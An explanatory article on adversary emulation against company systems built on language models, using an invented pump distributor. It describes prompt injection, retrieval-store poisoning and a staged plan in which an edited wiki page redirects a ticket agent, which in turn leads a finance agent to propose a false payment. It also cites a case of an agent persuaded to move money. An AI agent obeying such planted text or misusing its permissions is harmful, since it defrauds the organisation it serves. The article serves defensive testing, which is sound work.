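# Adversary emulation against enterprise systems built on language models

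## Language-model systems in a company, and what adversary emulation is

Adversary emulation is a controlled exercise that reproduces the known behaviour of a particular kind of attacker to test an organisation's defences. A security team acts out the attack on its own employer, with permission, and records which steps succeed and which the defenders notice. The practice developed around office networks, where an attacker steals passwords and moves from computer to computer. Many companies now also run systems built on a large language model, a program trained to continue text. These systems read internal documents on an employee's behalf, and some also send messages or change records. Text that the model reads and acts on gives an attacker another way in.

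An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call, such as search, email or a payment system.

### One question, from search to answer

An employee at Marlpit, an invented distributor of industrial pumps, asks the company's document assistant what discount an old customer gets on spare parts. The model's training data did not include Marlpit's contracts, so the assistant has to look the answer up. It does this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model, which then writes an answer. The passages come from an indexed collection of documents called the retrieval store. Marlpit's assistant follows the design Microsoft describes in its documentation of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail, chats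 and files.

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software turns each document into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. A search about discounts can then find a page that only mentions rebates. According to Microsoft's page on the index behind Copilot, the software picks up new files on shared sites once a day and edits to files already in the index immediately. An attacker, or a team imitating one, can therefore make text searchable sooner by editing an indexed page than by adding a new one. Companies can also use connectors to bring in content from outside sources.

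When the question arrives, an access check excludes from the results anything the signed-in employee could not open herself. The software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one reply, from the developers' standing instructions, the question and the passages that passed the check. The model writes an answer, and the software post-processes it and shows it to the employee.

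The access check controls who may read a document and does nothing about who wrote it. Authorship, though, decides who can influence the answer. At Marlpit the list of possible authors is long:

| Text in the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The vendor and Marlpit's administrators |
| The question | The employee, plus the author of anything she pastes in |
| Passages from shared files and the wiki | Any colleague with editing rights |
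| Passages from her mail | Anyone who can send her a message |
| Passages from connectors | Anyone who can write to the outside source |
| Results of earlier tool calls | Whoever wrote the records that the tool returned |
| Memory kept from earlier sessions | The assistant, drawing on any of the above |

So an attacker does not need to tamper with the model or the prompt that the user sees. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central problem of the design.

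If the assistant can also call tools, the same context produces actions as well as answers. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of an agent's work as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

where *p* is the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier actions and what came back from each, and *M*ₜ is stored memory. The model *f* samples the next action *a*ₜ from all of it together. Whatever the first tool call returns is therefore part of the input to the next one, including any text that a stranger wrote.

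Each action also runs under some account. A tool call may use the employee's own permissions, in which case the agent can reach only what she can, or it may use a service account, which belongs to a program and has the same permissions whoever is asking. Siu and colleagues draw this as a graph whose edges record who may reach which resource, and the agent is a node with its own edges. If the agent has an edge that the employee lacks, it can become a confused deputy, a program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates access control, which governs what data a system may reach, from action control, which governs what it may do at the moment it acts. The check in Marlpit's document search is access control only.

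### Why a model can take data for instructions

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for decades in SQL injection, where text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run. Language models have no equivalent, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Developers tag parts of the sequence as system instructions, user messages or tool output, and train models to give some tags priority over others. The model learns a tendency to follow these priorities, but no mechanism enforces them.

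The tendency can fail without any attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a small model as an email client, told it not to obey requests found inside emails, and asked it for summaries. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked the recipient to reply with a confirmation, and the model sent one.

They also proposed a way to measure the problem. Take a task *s*, some data *d*, and a short extra instruction *x*, and compare the model's behaviour when *x* sits in the data with its behaviour when *x* sits among the instructions:

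sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *g* is the model, *D* measures how far apart its two sets of likely outputs are, and E averages over many examples. A model that joined its two inputs together would score zero. Nobody can compute this score exactly for a real model, so experimenters add a question to the prompt and check the output for a word that shows the model answered it. For example, the task might be to judge the mood of a paragraph about a product launch, and the added question might ask for the name for a group of crows. If the output contains "murder", the model answered the question. The score is the share of cases in which the word disappears when the question moves from the instructions to the data, counting only cases in which the word appeared when the question was in the instructions. No model that Zverev and colleagues tested reached high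 separation, although those models are now several generations old.

Newer work gives a plausible reason why telling a model to ignore commands in documents works only some of the time. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell which tag surrounded a piece of text. They used identical text under every tag so that the probes could not rely on wording. They then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The probes classified passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation carried the user's tag. The tag hardly affected the result, which depended on the style of the text. Across 1,000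 attempts to make agents leak data, success rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, and other causes may well contribute.

Attacks on this weakness are called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the model writes the offending instruction, as when a customer tells a service assistant to ignore its rules and explain the company's internal pricing. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who never accesses the recruiter's system but hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

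Siu and colleagues narrow the definition of indirect prompt injection to instructions that come from an unauthenticated source and lead to an action that does not serve the user's task. The second condition excludes instructions such as the oven temperature on a recipe page, which a cooking agent should follow. The definition is harder to apply to payments. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe page that specifies a payment method, which they count as a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. But the purchase serves the user's task, so it passes their formal test for a secure action. An invoice with the wrong bank account poses the same problem, because paying invoices is a finance agent's task.

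*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, with an attack success rate (ASR, the share of attempts that meet a stated success condition) ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The security firm Gray Swan has kept running such competitions, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists unintended financial transactions among the harms that participants try to cause.

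The best models have since improved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker has a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 5, compared with 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though that result comes from Anthropic's own system card and concerns its own software. These results are compatible with OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). By the 15-attempt measure, a company that runs GPT-5.6 Sol faces ten times the risk of one that runs Opus 5, and a patient attacker can keep trying after 15 attempts. Failed attempts do leave traces, so David C advises companies to log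 and investigate failed tool calls.

### How adversary emulation differs from other tests

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-resourced attacker who pursues a chosen target over a long period. Lateral movement is spreading from the first compromised account, tool or agent to others, and Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) call it a core capability of APT campaigns in *Autonomous Adversary*. A technique is a catalogued method an attacker uses to pursue a goal such as persistence or data theft. An emulation team chooses techniques that match the attacker it is imitating from public catalogues such as ATT&CK for enterprise systems and ATLAS for AI systems. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends combining these two catalogues.

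Companies already pay for other kinds of security test. A vulnerability scanner checks machines for known flaws. In a penetration test, people look for flaws and exploit them. Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025) point out in *Bounty Hunter* that both usually cover a narrow set of systems and concentrate on the flaws themselves, whereas emulation runs through a complete attack and also tests whether the defenders detect it and respond. At Marlpit, a scanner might find an outdated server but would pass over a wiki page that every employee can edit, because wikis are meant to work that way. A penetration tester might show that an agent obeys text planted on that page and report this as a finding. An emulation team would then test whether this kind of attacker could use the planted text to make money and whether anyone at Marlpit would notice in time.

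Model developers also test whether a model will produce harmful text. StrongREJECT, a test set that Ye and colleagues used, consists of 313 harmful requests that a model should refuse. A good score on such a test gives Marlpit little assurance. Siu and colleagues note that an agent that resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, may still be open to prompt injection. A request to pay a supplier also contains nothing for a harmful-text filter to catch, because the harm depends on who asked for the payment and where the money goes.

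Many emulations skip the break-in and start with the attacker already holding some access, such as one employee's account. This is called an assumed breach. Happe and Cito (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* that attackers will get into internal networks sooner or later, so it is useful to find out how much damage they could do once inside. They add that only the attacker is simulated. The operations are real and run against the live network, and organisations do not run them regularly because of their cost. Starting inside saves time but does not show how hard it would have been to break in.

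### Marlpit's systems and the attacker's goal

Marlpit runs three systems built on language models.

| System | What it reads | What it can do | Whose permissions it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document assistant | Files, wiki pages and mail | Answer questions | The asking employee's |
| Ticket agent | Support tickets and the wiki | Edit customer records, message other agents | One service account, for every ticket |
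| Finance agent | Invoices, and messages from other agents | Propose payments, each of which a person must approve | Its own account, which cannot release money |

The emulated attacker tries to make the finance agent propose a payment to a test account controlled by Marlpit's security team. The attacker starts with the login of one warehouse employee, who can query the assistant, edit the wiki and open tickets but has no access to the finance system. The goal is limited to the proposal because the software can't go further without a person. It is also worth observing how the approver handles a false proposal, but that tests the approver rather than the software.

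OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The finance agent in the table has both, since suppliers write the invoices it reads and it proposes payments. The ticket agent cannot propose payments, but it can send messages to an agent that does, and anyone who can open a ticket can write text that the ticket agent reads.

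David C describes a design rule for such cases that came from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. Under this rule, the ticket agent could do no more when handling a ticket from the warehouse login than the warehouse employee could do alone. Marlpit has not adopted the rule, and the ticket agent's service account can edit every customer record even when the ticket comes from a stranger.

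## Turning threat reports into an emulation plan

An emulation plan lists, in order, the techniques the team will use in the exercise. For each technique, it records what must be true for it to work, what traces it should leave, and which harmless action will replace the damage a real attacker would do. The team takes the techniques from threat reports, in which security firms, AI developers and governments describe past intrusions. Many of these reports cover office networks, but far fewer cover systems like Marlpit's ticket agent, so the planner has to decide how far to rely on researchers' demonstrations in place of evidence from real attacks.

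### From a report to a sequence of steps

A threat report might say that intruders used a stolen login to list the other accounts in a company. The planner first separates the technique, Account Discovery, from its goal, which is to find out what the environment contains. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK and ATLAS, calls such a goal a tactic and names this one Discovery. The planner then adapts the technique to the target. At Marlpit, it works only if a warehouse login can open the staff directory, and it should leave a trace of repeated directory lookups by someone who normally makes none. Reading the directory does no damage, so the team needs no harmless substitute, only a rule against keeping personal data.

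Each step should also supply something that a later step needs. If no earlier step provides what a step needs, the team must find another technique to fill the gap or grant the missing piece, as an assumed breach grants the first login. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the part of MITRE that does research with member companies, describes Attack Flow in its *Blog Posts*. Attack Flow helps the team link steps by turning evidence from an incident into a connected flow.

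A longer list of techniques does not make a plan more realistic. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and mapped their behaviour to ATT&CK. The least skilled actors used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). One state-sponsored espionage campaign used 30 techniques, a similar number to many medium-risk actors, but received the maximum risk score of 100.

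That comparison comes from TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by a director at the data company Cribl. He argues that defenders learn more from order and timing. Account discovery, credential theft and a move to another system mean something different within a short window than when spread over days of routine work. A plan should therefore specify the pace of the steps as well as their order. Otherwise the exercise may test whether Marlpit's defenders notice a hurried attacker when the threat report described a slow one.

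A planner also doesn't need the newest methods. In a talk listed in MITRE ATT&CK's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary argued that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years. His argument is useful for the parts of a plan that involve logins and directories, but less so for agents, because few companies had them until recently.

### What ATT&CK and ATLAS cover

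ATT&CK describes how attackers behave in conventional computer systems, and MITRE (2026) says it is based on real-world observations. Its Enterprise section covers company networks, with separate sections for mobile devices and industrial control systems. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) for October, the Enterprise section of version 20, released on 13 October, contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (narrower variants of techniques). It also has entries on 178 groups and 57 campaigns, so a planner can choose an attacker and look up what it did.

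Version 20 also adds what the release notes call "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", along with a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. "AI-focused" presumably refers to attacks on AI systems and "AI-enabled" to attacks that use AI. If so, ATT&CK now overlaps with ATLAS, and a planner should search both.

The data file for version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue for AI systems, lists 16 tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The two that exist only in ATLAS are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as building a substitute model to practise on.

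Lateral Movement is one of the 16. MITRE created the entry on 27 October 2025, so older descriptions of ATLAS leave it out. The entry lists vector databases, the kind of index Marlpit's document search uses, as possible targets. It adds that agents may be valuable to an attacker because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, as Marlpit's ticket agent does.

Published technique counts disagree, mostly because they describe different releases:

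- MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for version 5.0.0, from September 2025.
- Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor's guide, gives 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for version 5.1.0, two months later.
- AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of MITRE's May 2026 data file, counts 16 tactics and 101 techniques.
- EC-Council, a training company, gives 170 techniques, a figure that may include sub-techniques.

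MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a plan should record the version it used. Matching ATLAS to ATT&CK also takes some care. The April edition of MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but ATLAS version 2026.07 still has a single Defense Evasion tactic.

Describing an attack on Marlpit would take entries from both ATT&CK and ATLAS. The use of a warehouse employee's login belongs in ATT&CK, and text on a wiki page that changes an agent's behaviour belongs in ATLAS. Some ATLAS definitions still reflect older attacks on machine learning. The entry for Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold, gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as its typical examples. An edited wiki page can also provide persistence without any change to the model, because the edit stays in place until someone removes it.

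### How much of the evidence comes from real attackers

Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has had a technique maturity field, which grades the evidence that a technique works. The lowest grade, Feasible, means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. The next two grades, Demonstrated and Realized, correspond roughly to realistic demonstrations by security teams and observed attacks, the two kinds of evidence in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* listing.

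A technique and its sub-techniques can have different grades, so a planner who copies the parent technique's grade may overstate the evidence for the variant in the plan. Version 2026.07 grades Search Open Technical Databases, the technique of studying a target's publications, as Demonstrated, but two of its three sub-techniques are only Feasible. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, while its sub-technique for datasets is Demonstrated. A planner may learn little about Marlpit even from a Realized grade, because downloading a public model is only preparation and does not show that a company's agent will obey a planted instruction.

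Reports on real attackers are mostly about people who used AI as a helper. In Anthropic's data, 560 of the 832 accounts used it for preparation such as writing malware, and 54 used it for lateral movement. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. IT-Online reports that use of AI for account discovery rose by 8.9% and use for phishing fell by 8.6%, which suggests a shift towards work done after the break-in.

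These accounts are not a random sample of attackers, because they include only those that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Anthropic also scored them by its own method. They still help Marlpit decide which attackers to imitate. If AI can carry out the later steps of an attack for less skilled people, as Anthropic concludes, an intruder with one warehouse login need not be an expert to go further.

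Other reports describe the same kind of use:

- Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes intruders who hit a transport organisation, government ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. They ran their own copies of NextChat, a chat interface for language models, on the servers they used for the operation.
- Google's threat analysts reported in November 2026 that attackers use language models to scan software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes, and build an attack on it, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's *Google* (2026). John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, also listed "LLMJacking", a term for stealing access to someone else's models. That does target a company's AI service, but the thief wants to use the model, and the company's documents and agents need not come into it.

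The state-sponsored espionage campaign that TechRadar describes is another case of attackers using AI. None of these reports documents a state-linked group planting instructions in a company's documents or taking over its agents. Such attacks may still have happened, because a study of how attackers use Claude would be unlikely to reveal them. For now, a team that attributes these steps to a known APT would be claiming more than the reports support. It can take the attacker's goals, patience and use of stolen logins from real cases, and mark the steps involving agents as drawn from research.

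### The promptware kill chain

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest collection of that research. A kill chain is an ordered list of the stages of an attack, which defenders use to decide where to interrupt it. Promptware is the paper's term for text, images or audio that act as malware by exploiting the language model in an application. The paper proposes seven stages and reviews 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below adds up the entries in its table of cases.

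| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets past a refusal or a rule ("jailbreaking") | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text gets the model to reveal what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | 17 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
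| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Data theft, fraud or other harm | 36 |

Reconnaissance comes after entry here, rather than before it as in a conventional intrusion, because the planted text can instruct the model to gather information about the system it is running in. Attackers can also skip stages. An attacker who already knows the application can write the later steps in advance without reconnaissance, which may be why only one case includes it.

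Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence. In the first, the text is stored in a document, email or calendar entry and takes effect only when the application retrieves it. In the second, the text enters the assistant's long-term memory and is loaded in every session, whatever the user asks. An edit to Marlpit's wiki would be the first kind, so it would work only if the ticket agent's search returned the edited page.

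Command and control requires persistence and an application that fetches untrusted content from the internet. Marlpit's ticket agent reads only tickets and the wiki, so it does not meet the second condition. But an attacker with a warehouse login could get much the same effect by editing the wiki page again, and a plan that relied on the definition to rule out remote control would omit this attack.

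#### How many cases cross four stages

The February 2026 version of the paper gives inconsistent totals for attacks that cross four or more stages. The total is at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, while the summary table and a count of the individual cases both give 22. Of those 22, none is from 2023, seven are from 2024 and 15 are from 2025 and January 2026, so the introduction's figure matches the count for the latest period alone. No case crosses more than five stages.

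Brodt and colleagues read this as steady growth in what attacks can do. Some of the growth is surely real, since newer products have memory and tools that an attack can use. But the rate of growth means little, because only three of the cases are from 2023 and the researchers chose incidents they considered prominent.

It also mixes published research with incidents. Most of the cases the text discusses in detail are demonstrations, many against products on sale at the time. One exception is the November 2024 theft of $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa. Brodt and colleagues describe the theft as the first real-world financial impact of promptware.

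#### Whether jailbreaking is privilege escalation

The name of the second stage is harder to defend. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no user accounts in the usual sense, and they define privilege as whether the model will use abilities that its training or standing instructions restrict. The comparison has some merit, because in both cases an attacker faces a boundary, and crossing it can make the later stages possible.

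At Marlpit, though, what the model is trained to refuse can differ from what the employee is not permitted to do. Suppose the warehouse employee gets the document assistant to curse, an example from Brodt and colleagues. The model has done something it was trained not to do, but the employee can't reach any new files or systems. If her ticket instead leads the ticket agent to change a customer's record, she has caused a change that her own account does not allow. Yet the model may not have done anything it was trained to refuse, because editing records is its job.

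Brodt and colleagues allow for this second case, writing that initial access may be enough if the model would perform the requested action under normal conditions. Such an attack would then involve no privilege escalation under their scheme, but it would under MITRE's, which defines the tactic as gaining higher-level permissions. MITRE's examples include accounts with permission to perform a specific function.

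Some entries in their case table also fit their definition only loosely. For GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, the privilege escalation column lists "Zero-click RAG". That describes how the text reached the model without the user clicking anything, but it doesn't include any refusal or rule.

The choice greatly affects the headline number. All 22 of the longer attacks have an entry in the privilege escalation column. Without that column, only nine attacks cross four or more stages.

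A plan should therefore record instruction escalation and permission escalation separately. In instruction escalation, the model treats untrusted text as if it came from the user or the developer. In permission escalation, the attacker causes an action or obtains data that their own account does not permit. The two need different fixes. Better training may reduce instruction escalation, while Marlpit could limit permission escalation by reducing the permissions of the ticket agent's service account, even if the model still followed untrusted text as often as before.

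### MITRE's emulation playbooks

MITRE has begun to write reusable emulation plans for AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) describes Secure AI, a project of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense with 16 partner organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. The project produced guidance and playbook structures for emulating threats against AI systems. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code uses Ansible, which sets up and runs software from scripts, so that a team can repeat a scenario with a different model.

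In May the code was not yet public, but Cunningham and Dotter said that MITRE planned to release it through the ATLAS pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and to connect it through new plugins to Caldera, MITRE's software for automating emulation. In August 2026, the MITRE ATLAS page on GitHub listed 16 repositories and described five of them. Those five included a question-answering agent and tools for browsing the catalogue, and none contained emulation code. MITRE may have released the playbooks elsewhere or since. There is an older Caldera plugin called Arsenal, but AI Era's *MITRE Corporation*, a secondary source, reports only limited updates to it in 2026.

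Even once released, a chatbot scenario would cover only part of what Marlpit needs. It could test whether a planted instruction changes an answer, but Marlpit's team has to write its own steps to test whether the instruction can pass from the ticket agent to the finance agent and lead to a payment proposal.

### A short plan for Marlpit

The plan runs from the warehouse login to the payment proposal. The control team approves every substitute in advance. Its members are the few people who know about the exercise, and they supervise it and can stop it.

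| Step and tactic | What must be true first | Expected trace | Safe substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn how payments begin (Discovery) | Warehouse staff can search the pages that describe the process | Questions to the assistant outside the employee's usual work | The team notes page titles and copies no contents |
| 2. Change what the ticket agent reads (Persistence) | The login can edit a page that the agent retrieves | An entry in the page history, then a retrieval of the new version | A page made for the exercise, with text that applies only to test tickets |
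| 3. Redirect the ticket agent (Privilege Escalation) | The agent acts on text from the page while handling a ticket | A tool call that the ticket gave no reason for | A change to a dummy customer record |
| 4. Reach the finance agent (Lateral Movement) | The finance agent accepts requests from the ticket agent | A message between agents with no invoice behind it | A message about an invented supplier |
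| 5. Obtain a payment proposal (Impact) | The finance agent can propose a payee named in a message | A new entry in the approval queue | The test account as payee, with a block on any release of money |

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Real attackers regularly do something like the first step. Researchers have demonstrated the second and third against several enterprise products, including Slack's assistant and Salesforce's Agentforce. In the Agentforce case, the attacker's text arrived through a web form for sales enquiries.

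The fourth step has less support. Eight of the 36 cases in Brodt and colleagues concern workplace assistants, and only one of those includes lateral movement. A closer match is AgentFlayer, a demonstration in which text in a ticket from Jira, a program for tracking work, reached the coding assistant Cursor. The attack then passed through a chain of connected systems and ended in stolen credentials. The fifth step is credible because the Freysa theft shows that an agent can be persuaded to move money. However, that agent could pay out directly, which Marlpit's cannot do.

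The team writes down which control should stop each step. Brodt and colleagues match countermeasures to stages, which gives a starting list. Filtering retrieved text might stop the second step, and limiting the ticket agent to the tools each ticket requires might stop the fourth. Human approval applies at the fifth, though Brodt and colleagues say it reduces the risk without removing it, because people make mistakes. They also recommend canary tokens, unique strings placed in sensitive data so that software raises an alert when someone reads or sends them. The team can put similar strings in its wiki page and follow them through the logs from one agent to the next.

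The plan also needs rules for failed attempts. A model may ignore a planted instruction once and follow it the next time. Most attempts failed in the competition that He and Zharmagambetov analysed, so one failed ticket is weak evidence that the third step doesn't work. Marlpit's team therefore decides beforehand how many tickets it will open. If all of them fail, the control team can send the finance agent the test message itself, so that the fourth and fifth steps can still be tested. The record must then state that the attacker did not reach those steps unaided.

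The second step depends most on details that the team can't get from a threat report. Someone with editing rights can add the text to the wiki, but the text will reach the ticket agent only if the search selects that page over all the others on the same subject.

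## Poisoning the retrieval store

Retrieval poisoning is planting content in a retrieval store so that the model later gives false answers or follows hidden instructions. For an edit to Marlpit's wiki to have any effect, the search must return the page, and the model must then act on what the page contains. The chance of success is the product of the two:

P(success) = P(search returns the page) × P(model acts on it, once returned)

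Published success rates often cover only whether the search returns the planted text or only whether that text changes what the system does. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures retrieval alone, because a planted document can push genuine evidence out of the results before the model follows any instruction. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) measures both in a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The search returned planted text every time, even with only one planted passage per question. Yet with five passages per question, the system gave the attacker's value for only 33 of 150 questions (22%). Marlpit's team should therefore log what the search returned as well as what the agent did, or it won't know why an attempt failed.

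### How a page reaches the model

The search gives the question a vector of its own and compares it with those of the indexed passages. The usual score is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. If all the vectors have length one, the score is their dot product:

sim(*q*, *d*) = **e**(*q*) · **e**(*d*)

Here **e**(*q*) is the vector of the question and **e**(*d*) is the vector of the document. The search returns the *k* documents with the highest scores, known as the top *k*. A planted document only has to score higher than the one that would otherwise take the last place.

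Suppose the attacker has planted a wiki page about discounts on spare parts, and Marlpit's document assistant gives the model three pages per question. Two employees ask about the discount for an old customer:

| Page | Score | Who can open it | Sales manager's results | Warehouse clerk's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount agreement | 0.82 | Sales staff | 1st | Removed by the access filter |
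| Planted wiki page | 0.80 | Everyone | 2nd | 1st |
| Terms of sale | 0.79 | Everyone | 3rd | 2nd |
| Old price list | 0.77 | Everyone | Not in the top three | 3rd |

For the sales manager, the planted page pushes out the old price list, but the model also receives the genuine agreement and has to choose between two figures. The clerk can't open the agreement, so the filter removes it and the planted page moves to the top. If the software picked the top three before filtering, the clerk's model would receive only two pages, one of them the planted page. A planted page in a folder that only warehouse staff can open would never reach the sales manager, so a company-wide wiki is a better place for an attacker to write.

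In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) tested a system that directs simulated drones and ground robots guarding a set of gates. For each command, the system retrieves three rules from a store of 60 and gives them to the model. A single planted rule ranked in the top three for 17 of 20 commands. For the command to secure all the gates, it scored 0.8436, narrowly above the best genuine rule at 0.8315. When an unknown vehicle approached the west gate, the planted rule scored 0.8310 and came third. It ranked highly for different commands because it used vocabulary common to most of them, which put its vector near the average of the likely commands.

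One planted rule makes up 1.6% of the store because the store holds only 61 rules. In a store of 100,000 pages, an attacker would need to plant about 1,600 pages to reach the same share. Each search returns three of the 61 rules, so even a rule picked at random would appear about 5% of the time. The 85% covers only retrieval, because Solanki and colleagues counted a mission as a failure whenever the planted rule reached the model, whatever the robots then did. Their attacker could write directly to the rule base and knew which model produced the vectors. A warehouse employee at Marlpit can write directly to the wiki but probably doesn't know which model produces its vectors.

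### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

A planted falsehood is a false statement the model takes as evidence, such as a wiki page that states twice the real discount for old customers. A planted instruction tells the model to do something, such as change a customer's record. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on retrieval stores in much the same way.

A planted falsehood can work without the instruction escalation that a planted instruction requires. The assistant is meant to answer from the pages it receives, so a model trained to ignore every command in a document can still repeat a wrong discount from it. Recent models' low attack success rates in prompt-injection competitions therefore give Marlpit little assurance about falsehoods. Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injected prompts can limit the harm after a passage reaches the model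 but does not by itself prevent poisoning of the store.

Some pages fall between the two. A page that misdescribes how Marlpit handles a certain kind of ticket contains no command, but an agent that follows procedures may act wrongly because of it. The planted rules in Solanki and colleagues' study work like this, since the system exists to apply whatever rules it finds. This is probably the more worrying kind for Marlpit's ticket agent, because a filter that looks for commands would find little, and the page would read like the other procedures on the wiki.

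An attacker who plants instructions must also get them retrieved. A page containing only a command is unrelated to anything an employee would ask about, so the search is unlikely to return it. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary prompt-injection attacks target the model without accounting for retrieval.

### PoisonedRAG and later attacks

Most later work builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. Each planted text has one part that makes the search return it and another that states the attacker's answer as fact (Korn, *Architecture Matters*, 2026). With five planted texts for each target question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

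Korn points out that the search in this test also returned five passages, so planted texts could fill all the places and leave nothing in the model's input to contradict them. The result shows that a model usually follows its sources when they all agree, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when one false page appears among several true ones.

A more recent experiment suggests that the attack needs fewer passages than the original design used. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), five planted passages changed the system's answer to the attacker's on 90 of 100 questions. When the experimenters removed all five, 87 of those 90 answers changed back. They then put the passages back one at a time, and in most cases a single passage was enough to bring back the attacker's answer.

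#### One planted page against four designs

Korn tested the harder case, with one planted document per question and an ordinary search that returned ten passages. The store held about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and all four systems used the same model, GPT-5-mini. The planted documents used the CorruptRAG method, describing the sources for the correct answer as outdated.

The attack succeeded on 81.9% of the questions in the ordinary design, where the software searches once and the model answers. It succeeded on 24.4% in a recursive language model, a design that treats a large body of text on the topic as data and has the model examine it piece by piece. The attack's success rate was between these two in a third design, which let an agent repeat its searches. When the store was not poisoned, the first two designs both answered about 92% of the questions correctly.

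The fourth design, MADAM-RAG, gives each passage to a separate copy of the model and has the copies debate. It failed to answer 41.4% of the questions even with a clean store. Korn built this version himself and warns that differences from the original may explain part of the weakness.

Korn also tried a false passage with no special wording, which showed where the attack's extra success came from. In three of the four designs, most of it came from wording that discredited other sources, rather than from better retrieval. This is uncomfortable for a company because genuine documents use the same language, as when Marlpit states in every new price list that the old one no longer applies.

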